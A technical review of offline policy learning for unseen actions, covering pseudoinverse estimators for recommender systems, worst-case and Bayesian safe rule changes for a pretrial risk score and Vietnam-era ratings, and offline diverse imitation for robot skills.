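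But a large title might cover the face, and the true rate might then be 0.07, the lowest of the four. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) measures such an interaction by taking the value of the combination, subtracting the values with each change alone, and adding back the value with neither. Here the interaction is 0.07 − 0.15 − 0.12 + 0.10 = −0.10. The three logged rates would be the same if it were zero.

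An additive estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right choice. The new thumbnail would still rank first with any interaction above −0.02. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) finds that an additive model still picks the best treatment when two components both help and reinforce each other. The model is likely to fail when the interaction opposes the separate effects, as with two drugs that each raise blood pressure but lower it when combined.

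### The pseudoinverse estimator

PONA builds on the pseudoinverse estimator, which Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, adapted to logs of web pages with several slots. It assumes that in each context x, the expected reward of an action is a sum with one term per feature:

q(x,a) = q₁(x, f₁(a)) + … + q_d(x, f_d(a))

The terms can differ in any way between contexts, so a large title may help one user and put off another. Within a context, though, a feature must contribute the same amount regardless of the other features.

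The estimator represents each action by a vector e(a) of zeros and ones, with a one for every feature value that the action has. It then computes

q̂(x,a) = e(a)ᵀ Γ⁺ θ

where θ is the average of r·e(a) over the logging policy's choices in that context, and Γ is the average of e(a)e(a)ᵀ. So θ records how much reward accompanies each feature value, and Γ records how often each pair of values appears together. Γ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Γ, a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which doesn't exist here because adding 0.01 to both title terms and subtracting it from both picture terms changes no action's value.

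For the new thumbnail, this gives a weight of 3 to each record of a face with a small title or a landscape with a large title, and −3 to each record of a landscape with a small title. With 1,000 showings of each, the estimate is (3 × 150 + 3 × 120 − 3 × 100)/3,000 = 0.17. The weights average 1, just as they would if the logs contained the new thumbnail, so the average doesn't warn an engineer that it is missing. In ordinary reweighting, the average weight falls short of 1 by the share of missing actions.

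Additivity also greatly reduces the data needed. A page with five slots and ten choices per slot has 100,000 versions. If the old policy filled the slots at random, ordinary reweighting would give a matching page a weight of 100,000, while the largest pseudoinverse weight would be 46. In Swaminathan and colleagues' test on search-engine logs, their estimator beat both ordinary reweighting and a reward model at moderate sample sizes, even though neither measure of user satisfaction was additive. But the policy they evaluated chose only among pages that were in the logs, so the test provides little evidence about new combinations.

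### When seeing each feature is not enough

Swaminathan and colleagues prove that their estimator is right on average if rewards are additive and the logging policy could have chosen every page the new policy might choose. Kishimoto and colleagues relax the second condition and require only that every feature value have some chance of appearing in every context.

That condition is too weak. Suppose the service had shown only landscapes with small titles, at 0.10, and faces with large titles, at 0.17. Every feature value appears in the logs, but the face and the large title always appear together, so nobody can tell which one attracts the clicks. Even if rewards are additive and the two missing thumbnails are worth 0.15 and 0.12, the pseudoinverse estimator assigns 0.135 to both, no matter how many records there are of the two logged thumbnails.

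The error in the proof is the assumption that if a change to the feature terms doesn't affect the value of any logged action, it doesn't affect the value of any new action either. But raising the landscape term by 0.02 and lowering the small-title term by 0.02 leaves the values of both logged thumbnails unchanged and raises the value of a landscape with a large title.

Under PONA's assumptions, logged data can determine a new action's value only if its feature vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of logged actions. *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (2023) illustrates this kind of rank condition with three yes-or-no treatments. If one of the eight combinations is missing and there is no three-way interaction, the other seven determine its value. If two are missing, the same assumption can leave one equation with two unknowns. An engineer can check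 the rank condition without looking at any rewards.

### Letting some features interact

Kishimoto and colleagues' Local Combination PseudoInverse (LCPI) estimator lets a chosen group of s features interact freely by adding the term q(x, f₁, …, f_s) to the sum. This term can take a different value for every combination of those features, so the logging policy has to cover every such combination in every context. The remaining features still have to be additive.

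LCPI can't predict the missing thumbnail in the two-feature example, because it would need records of that thumbnail to learn how faces interact with large titles. It can help if there is a third feature, such as the title's position. Suppose the service has shown all four combinations with the title at the top. Landscapes had click rates of 0.10 with a small title and 0.12 with a large one, while faces had 0.15 and 0.07. The service has also shown a landscape with a small title at the bottom, which had a rate of 0.13. Moving the title down seems to add 0.03, so LCPI predicts 0.18 for a face with a small title at the bottom. If all five thumbnails appeared equally often, the additive estimator would predict only 0.13, because it averages over the interaction between faces and large titles.

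*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) contains a similar result for experiments. If effects add up across groups of actions, joint data on each group are enough to identify the effect of all the actions together. Larger groups make the assumption more plausible, but they require more combinations in the logs. With three values per feature, a group of two features needs 9 combinations and a group of four needs 81. If all the features may interact, every action has to be in the logs, so none can be new.

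### Mixing two gradients

PONA learns a policy by gradient ascent, adjusting its parameters in small steps that raise the estimated value. The exact gradient is the average over contexts of

Σₐ π(a|x) q(x,a) ∇log π(a|x)

so each action pulls the policy toward itself in proportion to its expected reward. Since q is unknown, the learner has to estimate it.

The doubly robust gradient works like the doubly robust estimate described earlier, correcting a reward model's predictions q̂ with reweighted rewards. Each logged action adds the correction

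[π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ∇log π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

If the model predicts 0.12 for a thumbnail whose click rate is 0.15, the corrections add the missing 0.03 on average. This requires no assumption about how features combine, but the logs provide no corrections for new actions.

PONA averages the two gradients, weighting the LCPI gradient by κ and the doubly robust gradient by 1 − κ. A higher κ makes PONA rely more on the feature assumption and less on direct evidence about familiar actions.

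The mixing weight κ also discounts new actions if the doubly robust part assigns them a value of zero. In the two-feature example, the mixed estimate for the new thumbnail is 0.17κ, while the best logged one stays at 0.15. The new thumbnail has the higher estimate only if κ is above 0.88. At a κ of 0.5, a new action would need a predicted value twice that of the best logged action to match it.

Kishimoto and colleagues report that their doubly robust method never chose a new action, so its reward model evidently made no useful predictions for new actions. A doubly robust method with a feature-based reward model could choose them, and it would have been a stronger baseline.

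### A required share of new actions

To choose κ, Kishimoto and colleagues train a policy for each candidate value and pick the one with the highest estimated value on separate validation data. They can also require the policy's share of new actions to lie between a lower limit ρ_L and an upper limit ρ_U. With these limits, they maximize value subject to a constraint on novelty, whereas Safe OPG constrains value.

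A limit on novelty is much easier to enforce than a safety floor, because an engineer can measure the share of new actions without knowing any rewards. But meeting a required share can reduce the policy's value by an unknown amount.

Each policy in the table shows the new thumbnail on the given share of visits and the best logged thumbnail on the rest. The old policy's value was about 0.123, so a floor at 95% of that would be about 0.117.

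| Share of new thumbnail | Value if effects add up | Value with an interaction of −0.10 | Estimate by ordinary reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 20% | 0.154 | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| 40% | 0.158 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.060 |

With the interaction, the policy falls below the floor at a share of about 41%, while the additive estimate keeps rising.

An upper limit of 21% gives some protection, because the value then stays above 0.117 even if nobody clicks on the new thumbnail. Kishimoto and colleagues use the limits to control how readily the policy chooses new actions and don't derive them from a floor.

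### The synthetic study

Kishimoto and colleagues first tested PONA on simulated data with 243 actions, each defined by five features with three possible values. The logging policy slightly favored better actions and gave the new actions zero probability. The comparisons below use averages over 200 simulations.

Kishimoto and colleagues compared PONA with methods including ordinary reweighting, the doubly robust method, the additive pseudoinverse estimator, LCPI alone and two reward models. One reward model treated every action as a separate item, and the other used the actions' features. Only the feature-based model, the two pseudoinverse methods and PONA ever chose new actions. The researchers judged the methods partly by the average reward earned when the policy picked a new action.

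Most methods improved as the training data grew from 500 to 4,000 records. LCPI was especially good at picking new actions when it had 2,000 or 4,000 records, but its overall value was lower than the doubly robust method's. PONA matched the doubly robust method overall and picked new actions about as well as the feature-based reward model.

PONA also matched or slightly outperformed the doubly robust method at every share of new actions in the catalog. The additive estimator was mostly worse than LCPI and PONA, as expected in a simulation with built-in interactions. In Kishimoto and colleagues' workshop slides, PONA and LCPI also performed comparably to the doubly robust method when the number of interacting features varied.

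These results support using PONA to give new actions exposure with little loss of reward. They are weaker evidence that PONA raises total reward, since a method that ignored new actions usually did about as well.

The next test added an interaction among all five features, which violates LCPI's assumption. As this interaction grew, LCPI's overall value fell, while PONA's was less affected. Kishimoto and colleagues attribute this difference to the tuning step, which moved weight to the doubly robust gradient. Even when the interaction was strongest, PONA picked new actions about as well as the feature-based reward model did.

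That robustness depends on how the simulation breaks the assumption. The extra interaction affects both familiar and new actions, so a policy that relies too much on LCPI also makes worse choices among familiar actions, and validation data can reveal this. In the thumbnail example, an additive model fits the three logged rates perfectly and is wrong only about the new combination, so validation on logged thumbnails would not detect the error.

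Kishimoto and colleagues also raised the required share of new actions. The learned policies chose more new actions, as intended, but the policies' overall value fell. Lowering the upper limit reduced the share of new actions. The limits therefore control novelty, but the loss in value at a given share will differ from one system to another.

### The KuaiRec study

The second study used records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Most recommendation datasets contain each user's reactions to only a few items, so researchers can't tell how users would have reacted to different recommendations. *KuaiRec* (2022) presents a nearly complete table of 1,411 users' reactions to 3,327 videos, collected by inserting the videos that these users hadn't watched into their recommendations. This table lets researchers directly test policies that choose "new" videos.

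Kishimoto and colleagues used the watch ratio, the time watched divided by the video's length, as the reward. They described videos by a tag and three levels of category, from broad to narrow, and reduced each feature to 15 values, which left 117 actions. They excluded some of these actions from the logging policy and ran 50 simulations.

PONA again had about the same overall value as the doubly robust method, and it picked much better new videos than the feature-based reward model. The reward model and the additive estimator did no better than random choice among new videos, and sometimes did worse. Kishimoto and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of values per feature. On this dataset, they varied the number of records and the share of new videos in the catalog but not the required share of new videos, so the evidence on how value responds to a novelty requirement comes only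 from the simulation.

The theory can't fully explain PONA's success here. LCPI allowed the tag, the broadest category and the narrowest category to interact. Those three features have 15³ = 3,375 possible combinations, and 117 actions can cover at most 117 of them. Kishimoto and colleagues chose the familiar videos to meet the coverage condition as far as possible.

The category hierarchy is another difficulty because, in a strict hierarchy, the narrowest category determines the ones above it. Two different actions could then never share the same tag, broadest category and narrowest category. Any such overlap between new and familiar videos would have to come from missing labels or from the grouping into 15 values. PONA may therefore have benefited from partial similarities between videos that its guarantee does not cover.

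### How to choose the mixing weight

Kishimoto and colleagues tried κ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They write that they chose the one with the best policy value on validation data, and that engineers can estimate the policy value by reweighting or with a doubly robust estimator. They do not specify which method, if either, they used in the experiments. In a simulation they could also have used the true policy values, which a company would not have.

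The choice matters because ordinary reweighting counts the reward of new actions as zero. In the table of thumbnail policies, it favors the policy with no new thumbnails, and its estimates would be the same even if the new thumbnail were excellent. If a 20% share of new thumbnails were required, it would favor the policy with the smallest share that meets the requirement. A doubly robust estimate values new actions only through its reward model, so it favors bad new actions as well as good ones if the model predicts high rewards for them.

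The pseudoinverse estimator would give new actions a value in validation, but validation would then rely on the same assumption as training. If the large title covers the face, both steps predict 0.17.

Tuning can fail even without new actions. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, ran 1,000 tuning trials on a simulated problem with ten actions and 1,000 validation records. The estimated value kept rising during the search. But when the logging policy was good, the selected policy was significantly worse than the logging policy, even though the search had started from the logging policy. PONA chooses among only five candidates, so it has far fewer chances to pick one whose value is overestimated.

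### Why a confidence bound is not enough

PONA does not guarantee a minimum policy value with a stated probability. Swaminathan and colleagues derive an error bound for the pseudoinverse estimator, and the same calculation extends to new actions that pass the rank check. An engineer could subtract this bound from the estimated value and require the result to exceed a chosen minimum.

Such a bound accounts only for sampling noise. With 300,000 records of the three thumbnails, the 95% lower bound on the new thumbnail's click rate would be 0.155. If the interaction is −0.10, the true rate is 0.07, and more data would make the engineer more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

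Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, prove that this kind of error is unavoidable. They consider a learner that knows everything except the size of one interaction between components that have appeared separately but never together. If the interaction could be as large as 0.10 in either direction, no method can guarantee an error below 0.10, however many measurements it has of the separate components. The thumbnail's value could therefore be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.27, and a floor would have to use 0.07.

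Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either, because they can all make the same wrong prediction. In their materials-science experiments, Sevi and Laulainen found that disagreement among models before any joint measurements was a poor indicator of which pairs of elements would be hard to predict.

### What would justify trusting the features

The rank check comes first because, if it fails, the estimate is partly arbitrary even if the assumption is true. A further test is to hide every record of some familiar combinations, predict their values from the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden rewards. Holding out random records isn't enough, because the same combinations would remain in the training data. The hidden combinations should also resemble the new ones. If designers have always avoided large titles over faces, accurate predictions for other thumbnails are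 weak evidence that predictions for that combination will be accurate.

The features must also capture whatever affects an action's value, because PONA gives two actions with identical features the same value. The KuaiRec study avoids this problem by reducing thousands of videos to 117 feature combinations. But for a service choosing among new films, two recent comedies with the same features can differ greatly in value.

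Gijsen and colleagues point out that effects can be additive on one measurement scale and interact on another. Suppose a click rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with one change and to 0.7 with another. Adding the two increases predicts a rate of 1.0 when both changes are present, while adding the effects on the log-odds scale predicts about 0.90. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they combine drugs, and often use a null model in which the fractions of cells that survive each drug multiply.

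Knowledge of how actions work can provide evidence that is missing from the logs. Tang and colleagues argue that additivity is more plausible when treatments act through different mechanisms, and that doctors already know many of the important drug interactions. Their sepsis simulator has three treatments, which can be combined in eight ways. With fewer than 5,000 simulated patient histories from a random policy, an additive model did better than one that treated each combination separately. With more data, the separate model eventually did better, because the additive model's bias did not shrink. When the logs never contained the best treatment, the additive model did better even with large samples.

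The results on real patients are less conclusive. The additive policy's estimated score was 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, compared with 90.3 for the doctors.

The most direct evidence is a small trial of the new combinations. About 100 showings would usually distinguish a click rate of 0.17 from one of 0.07. Trying every combination would take too long when there are many possible interactions, but Sevi and Laulainen show that it may not be necessary. If r unknown numbers describe all the missing interactions, a well-designed set of m joint measurements gives an average squared error proportional to r/m. In tests on 60 pairs of elements, with 15 joint measurements per pair, a set of candidate interactions based on what the existing data could not reveal typically gave about 25% less squared error than a generic set of the same size.

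## Pretrial risk scores: changing a rule that never varied

The recommenders above learned from logging policies that sometimes made different choices for similar users. But many public rules, such as benefits formulas and medical scores, always give the same answer for the same facts, partly because officials want them to be transparent. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) looked for improvements to one such rule, a risk assessment used in Dane County, Wisconsin, to help judges decide whether to release people awaiting trial.

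### Why the logs contain no comparisons

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for facts such as an arrestee's age, current charge and earlier convictions. It produces one score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of any new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime. Everyone with at least 4 points on the violence scale gets the flag. Fixed rules turn these results into a recommendation on bail and supervision, and the judge then decides.

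Here the policy's action is the score, and the logging policy gives each kind of arrestee one score with probability 1. Flagged and unflagged people both appear in the logs, so neither action is new. But everyone with 5 points was flagged, so any change to the rule would give some people a score that nobody of their kind has in the logs. SPIBB, which copies the old policy wherever records are missing, would leave the rule unchanged.

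Reweighting also fails, because the importance weight of a changed score has a zero in its denominator. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* considers treating these undefined terms as zero. Every changed score then adds zero to a rule's estimated value, so the existing rule ranks highest as long as avoiding a crime is valued highly enough relative to the burden of a flag.

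In an experiment in the county, researchers randomized whether a single judge received the PSA in each of 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge received it in 948 of them. The scoring rule never varied, so the experiment can measure the effect of showing a judge the existing score, but not the effect of showing a different one.

### Choosing by the worst case

Consider a rule that only decides whom to flag. Let x be an arrestee's points, and let a be 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Let m(a,x) be the probability that an arrestee with x points commits no new violent crime after receiving a. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the cost of a flag at 1 and the cost of a new violent crime at u. The value of a rule π is then

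V(π) = Σₓ p(x) [u · m(π(x),x) − π(x)]

where p(x) is the share of arrestees with x points. This is the usual policy value with the flag's cost subtracted.

The logs contain the outcomes needed to estimate m only where the new rule agrees with the old one. Where the rules disagree, m could be anything from 0 to 1. The sum is therefore partially identified, meaning that even unlimited logged data would narrow it only to a range.

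The method narrows that range by assuming that m belongs to a class of functions, such as those that change slowly from one score to the next. Any function in the class that matches the observed outcomes might be the true one. For each candidate rule, the method finds which of these functions makes the rule do worst relative to the existing rule. It then chooses the candidate with the best worst case, a criterion known as maximin.

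If the true function is in the class, the chosen rule can't be worse than the existing one. The existing rule is itself a candidate, and its improvement over itself is zero under every function, so the chosen rule's worst-case improvement must be at least zero. Its real improvement can't be lower than that, because the worst case is taken over a class that includes the true function. If the true function is outside the class, this argument fails, and we may not be able to tell from the logs.

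### How far one threshold can move

Suppose a county flags everyone with 4 or more points and has 100 arrestees at each score from 4 to 7. The rate of new violent crime is 5% at 3 points, where nobody is flagged, and 5% at every flagged score. A new violent crime counts as 15 times as bad as a flag. Assume that one extra point can change the crime rate among unflagged people by at most 3 percentage points. Such a limit on how steeply a function can change is called a Lipschitz condition.

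People with 4 points would then have a crime rate of at most 8% without their flags. Removing 100 flags gains 100 and adds at most three crimes, which subtract 45, so the worst-case gain is 55. The same calculation for the other scores gives the following results.

| Points | Crimes with the flag | Most crimes without it | Worst-case gain from removing the flag | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
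| 4 | 5 | 8 | 55 | 55 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 65 |
| 6 | 5 | 14 | −35 | 30 |
| 7 | 5 | 17 | −80 | −50 |

The maximin rule raises the threshold to 6, so people with 4 or 5 points are no longer flagged. A threshold of 7 would still have a positive worst case and meet a safety floor set at the old rule's value. Abolishing the flag could leave the county worse off than before.

The maximin rule may be more cautious than necessary. If the flag has no effect on crime, abolishing it would gain 400, but the maximin rule would gain only 200. More records collected under the old rule wouldn't reduce that difference, because everyone with 6 or 7 points would still have a flag.

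The chosen threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If one point could change the crime rate by up to 6 percentage points, only people with 4 points could safely lose their flags. With the original limit of 3 percentage points, the existing rule would stay in place if a violent crime were counted as more than about 33 times as bad as a flag.

### What sampling error adds

The example uses exact crime rates, but a real county has only estimates. Ben-Michael and colleagues put a confidence band around the observed outcomes and take the worst case over every function in the class that fits inside the band. If the true rate at 3 points could be as high as 7%, the worst-case gain falls from 55 to 25 at 4 points and from 10 to −20 at 5 points, so the threshold moves only to 5.

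Searching through many rules adds a second error, because some will look good by chance. For a rule with two possible scores, Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the existing rule is at most

6C [R + 2√(ln(1/δ)/n)]

with probability at least 1 − α − δ. Here 1 − α is the confidence level of the band, C is the largest utility in absolute terms, and R measures how easily the candidate rules can fit noise.

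This limit shrinks as the number of cases n grows, but it is very loose for a study of this size. With 1,891 cases and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone allows a loss equivalent to about 48 extra violent crimes per 100 arrestees. SPIBB's guarantee is similarly loose at practical thresholds.

The simulations in the supplemental appendix are more encouraging. With 500 to 2,000 records, the learned rules improved on the existing one on average, at every confidence level and Lipschitz limit that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried. A competing method fitted a curve to the observed outcomes and treated its extrapolations as accurate, and its rules did much worse than the existing one. It was a weak competitor, however, because the curve was a fourth-degree polynomial fitted to five distinct scores, and such curves often take extreme values outside the range of their data.

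### Changing the threshold in Dane County

For the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues made assumptions about the effect of showing the judge the PSA, compared with not showing it. Crime rates may differ greatly between kinds of arrestees, but this effect probably differs less. The cases without the PSA therefore make a tighter assumption plausible.

Their first analysis kept the point system and changed only the flag's threshold. They set the Lipschitz limits to the largest jump in the estimated effect between neighboring scores, which was 1.6 percentage points among unflagged scores and 43.3 among flagged ones. They then multiplied both limits by a safety factor between 1 and 10.

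The low limit allows fairly precise predictions about removing flags, but the high limit leaves the effect of adding flags almost completely uncertain. The analysis could therefore support a more lenient rule but had almost no way to support a stricter one.

At 80% confidence, the method raised the threshold from 4 to at least 6 whenever a violent crime was treated as at most 7 times as bad as a flag, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of 6 would remove 95% of the flags. When crimes were given more weight, the result depended on the safety factor. With a factor of 3, the method kept the existing threshold once a crime was treated as 13 times as bad as a flag.

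The method could recommend such a large change because showing the judge the PSA had no meaningful effect on violent crime except among arrestees with 6 points, the highest number in the data. Among those with 5 points, the judge required cash bail over 30 percentage points more often when shown the PSA, yet violent crime did not meaningfully fall.

The analysis is weakest in its limit of 1.6 percentage points per step, which comes from people who scored 0 to 3 but is applied to people who scored 4 to 6. The jump of 43 percentage points in the flagged group occurred between scores of 5 and 6, so effects may change abruptly at the top of the scale. Even a safety factor of 10 allows a change of only 16 percentage points per step. Much of the jump could be noise, since only about one flagged arrestee in 20 scored 6, but the logs can't show what would happen to these people without a flag.

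### Changing the points themselves

A second analysis kept the threshold at 4 and let the method choose new whole-number weights for the flag's risk factors. Ben-Michael and colleagues first assumed that the factors' effects add together, as in the models behind PONA. People with and without each factor appear in both the flagged and unflagged groups, and a diagnostic confirmed that the only remaining error was sampling error.

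At 80% confidence, the learned rule flagged no one when a violent crime was treated as equally harmful as a flag. When the crime was treated as moderately more harmful, the rule gave less weight to violent charges and earlier violent convictions than the existing rule did. The two rules matched once a crime was treated as at least 14 times as harmful as a flag. Lower confidence levels led to larger changes. With no allowance for sampling error and crimes treated as more than 12 times as harmful, the method also flagged some people whom the existing rule did not.

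Ben-Michael and colleagues then allowed pairs of factors to interact, which left almost no room to change the rule. A person over 20 with a violent current charge and three earlier violent convictions scores at least 4 points and so always gets a flag. The data therefore contain no record of how judges would treat such a person without one.

A test found no evidence of interactions among unflagged arrestees (p = 0.75) and some among flagged ones (p = 0.067). But it had to leave out the pairs that always trigger a flag, which matter most for deciding whether to remove the flag. The additive result therefore depends on an assumption that can be only partly checked against the data.

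The analyses of the other parts of the PSA were less informative still.

| Part that may change | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag threshold | Limited change per point, safety factor 3 | Existing rule at costs of 13 or more, at 80% confidence |
| Flag weights | Effects add up | Existing rule at costs of 14 or more, at 80% confidence |
| Flag weights | Pairs may interact | No reliable change at costs above 1 |
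| Weights for the other two risk scores | Effects add up, or pairs may interact | No change |
| Bail recommendation | Effects add up | Changes only at low cost and low confidence |

The other two risk scores have six levels each, so learning the effects of their risk factors would require seeing all six levels for every value of a factor. The bail recommendation combines those two scores in a table, and recommendations can be compared in the logged data only in the middle of that table. Only three cases with an intermediate new-crime score of 3 were recommended cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that finding no safe change is not evidence that the existing rule is good.

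### What should a flag cost?

The case for fewer flags depends on the cost ratio, which Ben-Michael and colleagues leave to policymakers and the communities affected. As a benchmark, they cite a survey in which half the respondents said being assaulted was as bad as between five days and six months of detention. For them, an assault was between one sixth and six times as bad as a month in jail. All ratios in this range are low enough to support changing the flag.

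But a flag does not always lead to detention. If 30 flags in 100 led to a month in jail and the rest had no effect, a ratio of 6 for detention would become 20 for a flag. At 80% confidence, the additive analysis would then return the existing rule, and so would the threshold analysis with a safety factor of 3. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a higher benchmark may be appropriate for flags.

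They also tried placing the cost on the judge's decision to require cash bail. That decision is closer to the actual harm, but using it requires predicting how the judge would have responded to different scores. With this cost, the method found changes only with no allowance for sampling error. The evidence for a more lenient flag is therefore much weaker if the aim is to avoid unnecessary bail and detention.

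### Limiting the chance of harm

Maximin gives unlikely functions as much influence as likely ones. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023) instead start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and update it with the data. They applied this approach to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in the Vietnam War to rate each region's security from 1 to 5. Commanders consulted the ratings when choosing targets for air strikes. The system combined 20 survey-based scores using fixed tables, so it too was deterministic.

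For each kind of region and each possible change of rating, the updated model gives an expected benefit and a probability that the change makes the average outcome worse for those regions. The method chooses the rule that maximizes the total expected benefit while keeping the average probability of harm at or below a limit ε. Both quantities are sums over kinds of regions, so choosing the rule is a standard optimization problem with one linear constraint.

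Jia and colleagues illustrate the constraint with two groups that currently receive no treatment. The estimated benefit is 10 for one group, with a variance of 100, and 1 for the other, with a variance of 0.1. The probability of harm is about 16% in the first group and less than 0.1% in the second. If the groups are the same size, the average risk from treating everyone is 8%. A limit of 5% would restrict treatment to the second group and cut the expected gain per person from 5.5 to 0.5.

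In simulations with 50 to 500 records, stricter limits reduced the share of people in groups that the new rule made worse off. A limit of about 5% also produced a higher average value than no limit, especially when the data were scarce or noisy, because it blocked changes based on chance patterns.

The prior plays much the same role as the Lipschitz limit in the earlier method. When the simulated old rule was deterministic, a smoother prior led the method to extrapolate further, and the learned rules harmed more groups. A Bayesian probability of harm can therefore be too low if the prior is wrong about situations that never appear in the logs.

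The wartime data cover 1,954 regions in the last quarter of 1969. Jia and colleagues measured regional safety, economic conditions and civic life in January 1970. With a risk limit of 10%, the learned tables rated most regions as more secure, which would probably have meant fewer air strikes. The tables also relied more on social and economic scores and less on military ones.

Dell and Querubin had already found in 2018 that the air strikes were largely counterproductive. They compared regions just above and just below a rating cutoff, which requires far less extrapolation. Their finding supports the direction of the learned change, but it is weaker support for the new tables, because these alter ratings far from any cutoff and the two studies share much of their data. The policy-learning analysis also did not penalize raising a rating, so it left out any military disadvantage that didn't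 show up in the three outcomes.

### Objections to averaging over people

A rule can have a higher average value and still harm many people. Jia and colleagues compare a policy that raises utility by 4 for half the population and lowers it by 2 for the other half with a policy that raises everyone's utility by 1. Both have an average gain of 1, so they either both meet a floor on policy value or both fail it. Their measure of risk is 50% for the first policy and zero for the second.

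Choosing a policy by its worst case has the same weakness if the worst case is only for the total. In the threshold example, moving the cutoff to 7 has a positive worst case overall, but it could cause a net loss among people with 6 points.

A limit on the average probability of harm reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With a limit of 10%, a policy could still be certain to harm a group that makes up a tenth of the population, as long as everyone else was safe. The measure also counts a tiny loss the same as a disastrous one. And the groups depend on which facts the designer includes, so a group that benefits on average may contain a smaller one that suffers.

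*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) considers utilities that depend on what would happen to the same person with and without an action. This creates a different difficulty, because nobody observes both outcomes. Suppose removing the flag from people with 4 points would raise their violent crime rate from 5% to 8%. Then between 3 and 8 of every 100 such people would commit a violent crime only if unflagged, and between 0 and 5 would do so only if flagged.

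The average is the same in all these cases. A policymaker who thinks causing a crime is worse than failing to prevent one would want to know which case is true, but even a randomized trial of the flag couldn't determine that without further assumptions.

Some harms also depend on how many people a rule affects. Jailing many members of one community may do more damage than the individual detentions would do separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a version in which the penalty for each flag rises with the share of arrestees flagged, so the overall utility is no longer an average of separate individual utilities. As they increased this extra penalty, the learned rule flagged fewer people.

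The safety guarantee applies only to the utility the policymaker chose. An arrestee and a victim of violent crime could reasonably assign very different utilities to the same flag, so a rule that is safe under one person's utility may be unsafe under the other's.

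## Robot skills: different behaviors within an imitation limit

Each method so far deploys one policy at a time. A robot may need several, because the usual way of doing a task can stop working when the surroundings change. A four-legged robot that always climbs over a low box will get stuck in front of a high one unless it has also learned to walk around it.

*Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced Diverse Offline Imitation (DOI), which learns a set of policies from logs without rewards. It uses a large log of states and actions from many behaviors, plus a record of the states an expert visited. The expert's actions can be missing, as when a robot learns from a human demonstration. DOI makes the policies as different from one another as it can while keeping each one to much the same states as the expert. *Dual-Force*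 (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) kept this aim but replaced DOI's measure of diversity, which had been hard to train.

### Measuring closeness to an expert

A policy's state occupancy is roughly the share of its time that it spends in each state:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The discount factor γ gives earlier steps more weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The imitation limit caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's occupancy and the expert's:

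D(d_π‖d_E) = Σₛ d_π(s) log[d_π(s)/d_E(s)] ≤ ε

Suppose a robot can walk with its body at three heights, and its height is the only thing that matters about its state.

| Body height | Share of the log | Share of the expert's time | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1/3 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 25 cm | 1/3 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 cm | 1/3 | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Policies A and B both have a divergence of 0.32 from the expert, so a limit of 0.5 allows them and a limit of 0.2 does not. Always walking at 25 cm gives a divergence of 0.22, and always walking at 20 cm gives 2.30. With a limit of zero, every policy has to copy the expert's mixture exactly, so the policies cannot be diverse. If the expert had never walked at 30 cm, any policy that did so would have an infinite divergence, and no value of ε would allow it.

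### Why a classifier is an unstable measure of diversity

DOI trains a classifier to guess which policy visited a given state. With n policies, policy z's diversity reward is proportional to log[n·q(z|s)], where q(z|s) is the probability the classifier gives policy z in state s. With three policies, random guessing gives a reward of log 1 = 0, and a classifier that is always right gives log 3, or about 1.10. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and policies, which measures how much a state reveals about the policy that reached it.

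*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that this measure can give even minor differences the full reward, as long as the classifier can detect them. With accurate enough sensors, two policies that always walk at 25.0 and 25.2 cm would score as well as two that walk at 20 and 30 cm.

Training the classifier is harder offline than online. Online, the robot runs each new policy, and the classifier trains on the states it visits. Offline, the classifier trains on old states, reweighted to resemble those the new policy would visit, and the weights are inaccurate because the policy has taken only a few training steps since the last update. The classifier's predictions then change the reward, which changes the policies again. If the policies are similar early on, the classifier can't tell them apart, so they earn almost no reward for becoming more different.

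Vlastelica and colleagues found that their classifier tended to collapse and give every policy the same probability. They added a bonus for states on which several classifiers disagreed, but they warn that the bonus may help only at first.

### A force that vanishes at a chosen distance

Dual-Force needs no classifier to measure diversity. An engineer chooses some measurable features φ(s), such as joint positions or speeds, and the method computes each policy's average, ψ = E[φ(s)], over the states it visits. Let ℓ be the distance from a policy's average to the nearest other policy's average. Each policy contributes

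0.5ℓ² − 0.2ℓ⁵/ℓ₀³

to the diversity objective, where ℓ₀ is the distance the engineer wants. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, designed this formula for robots that learn by practice. They modeled it on the Van der Waals forces that hold atoms in a crystal at equal distances.

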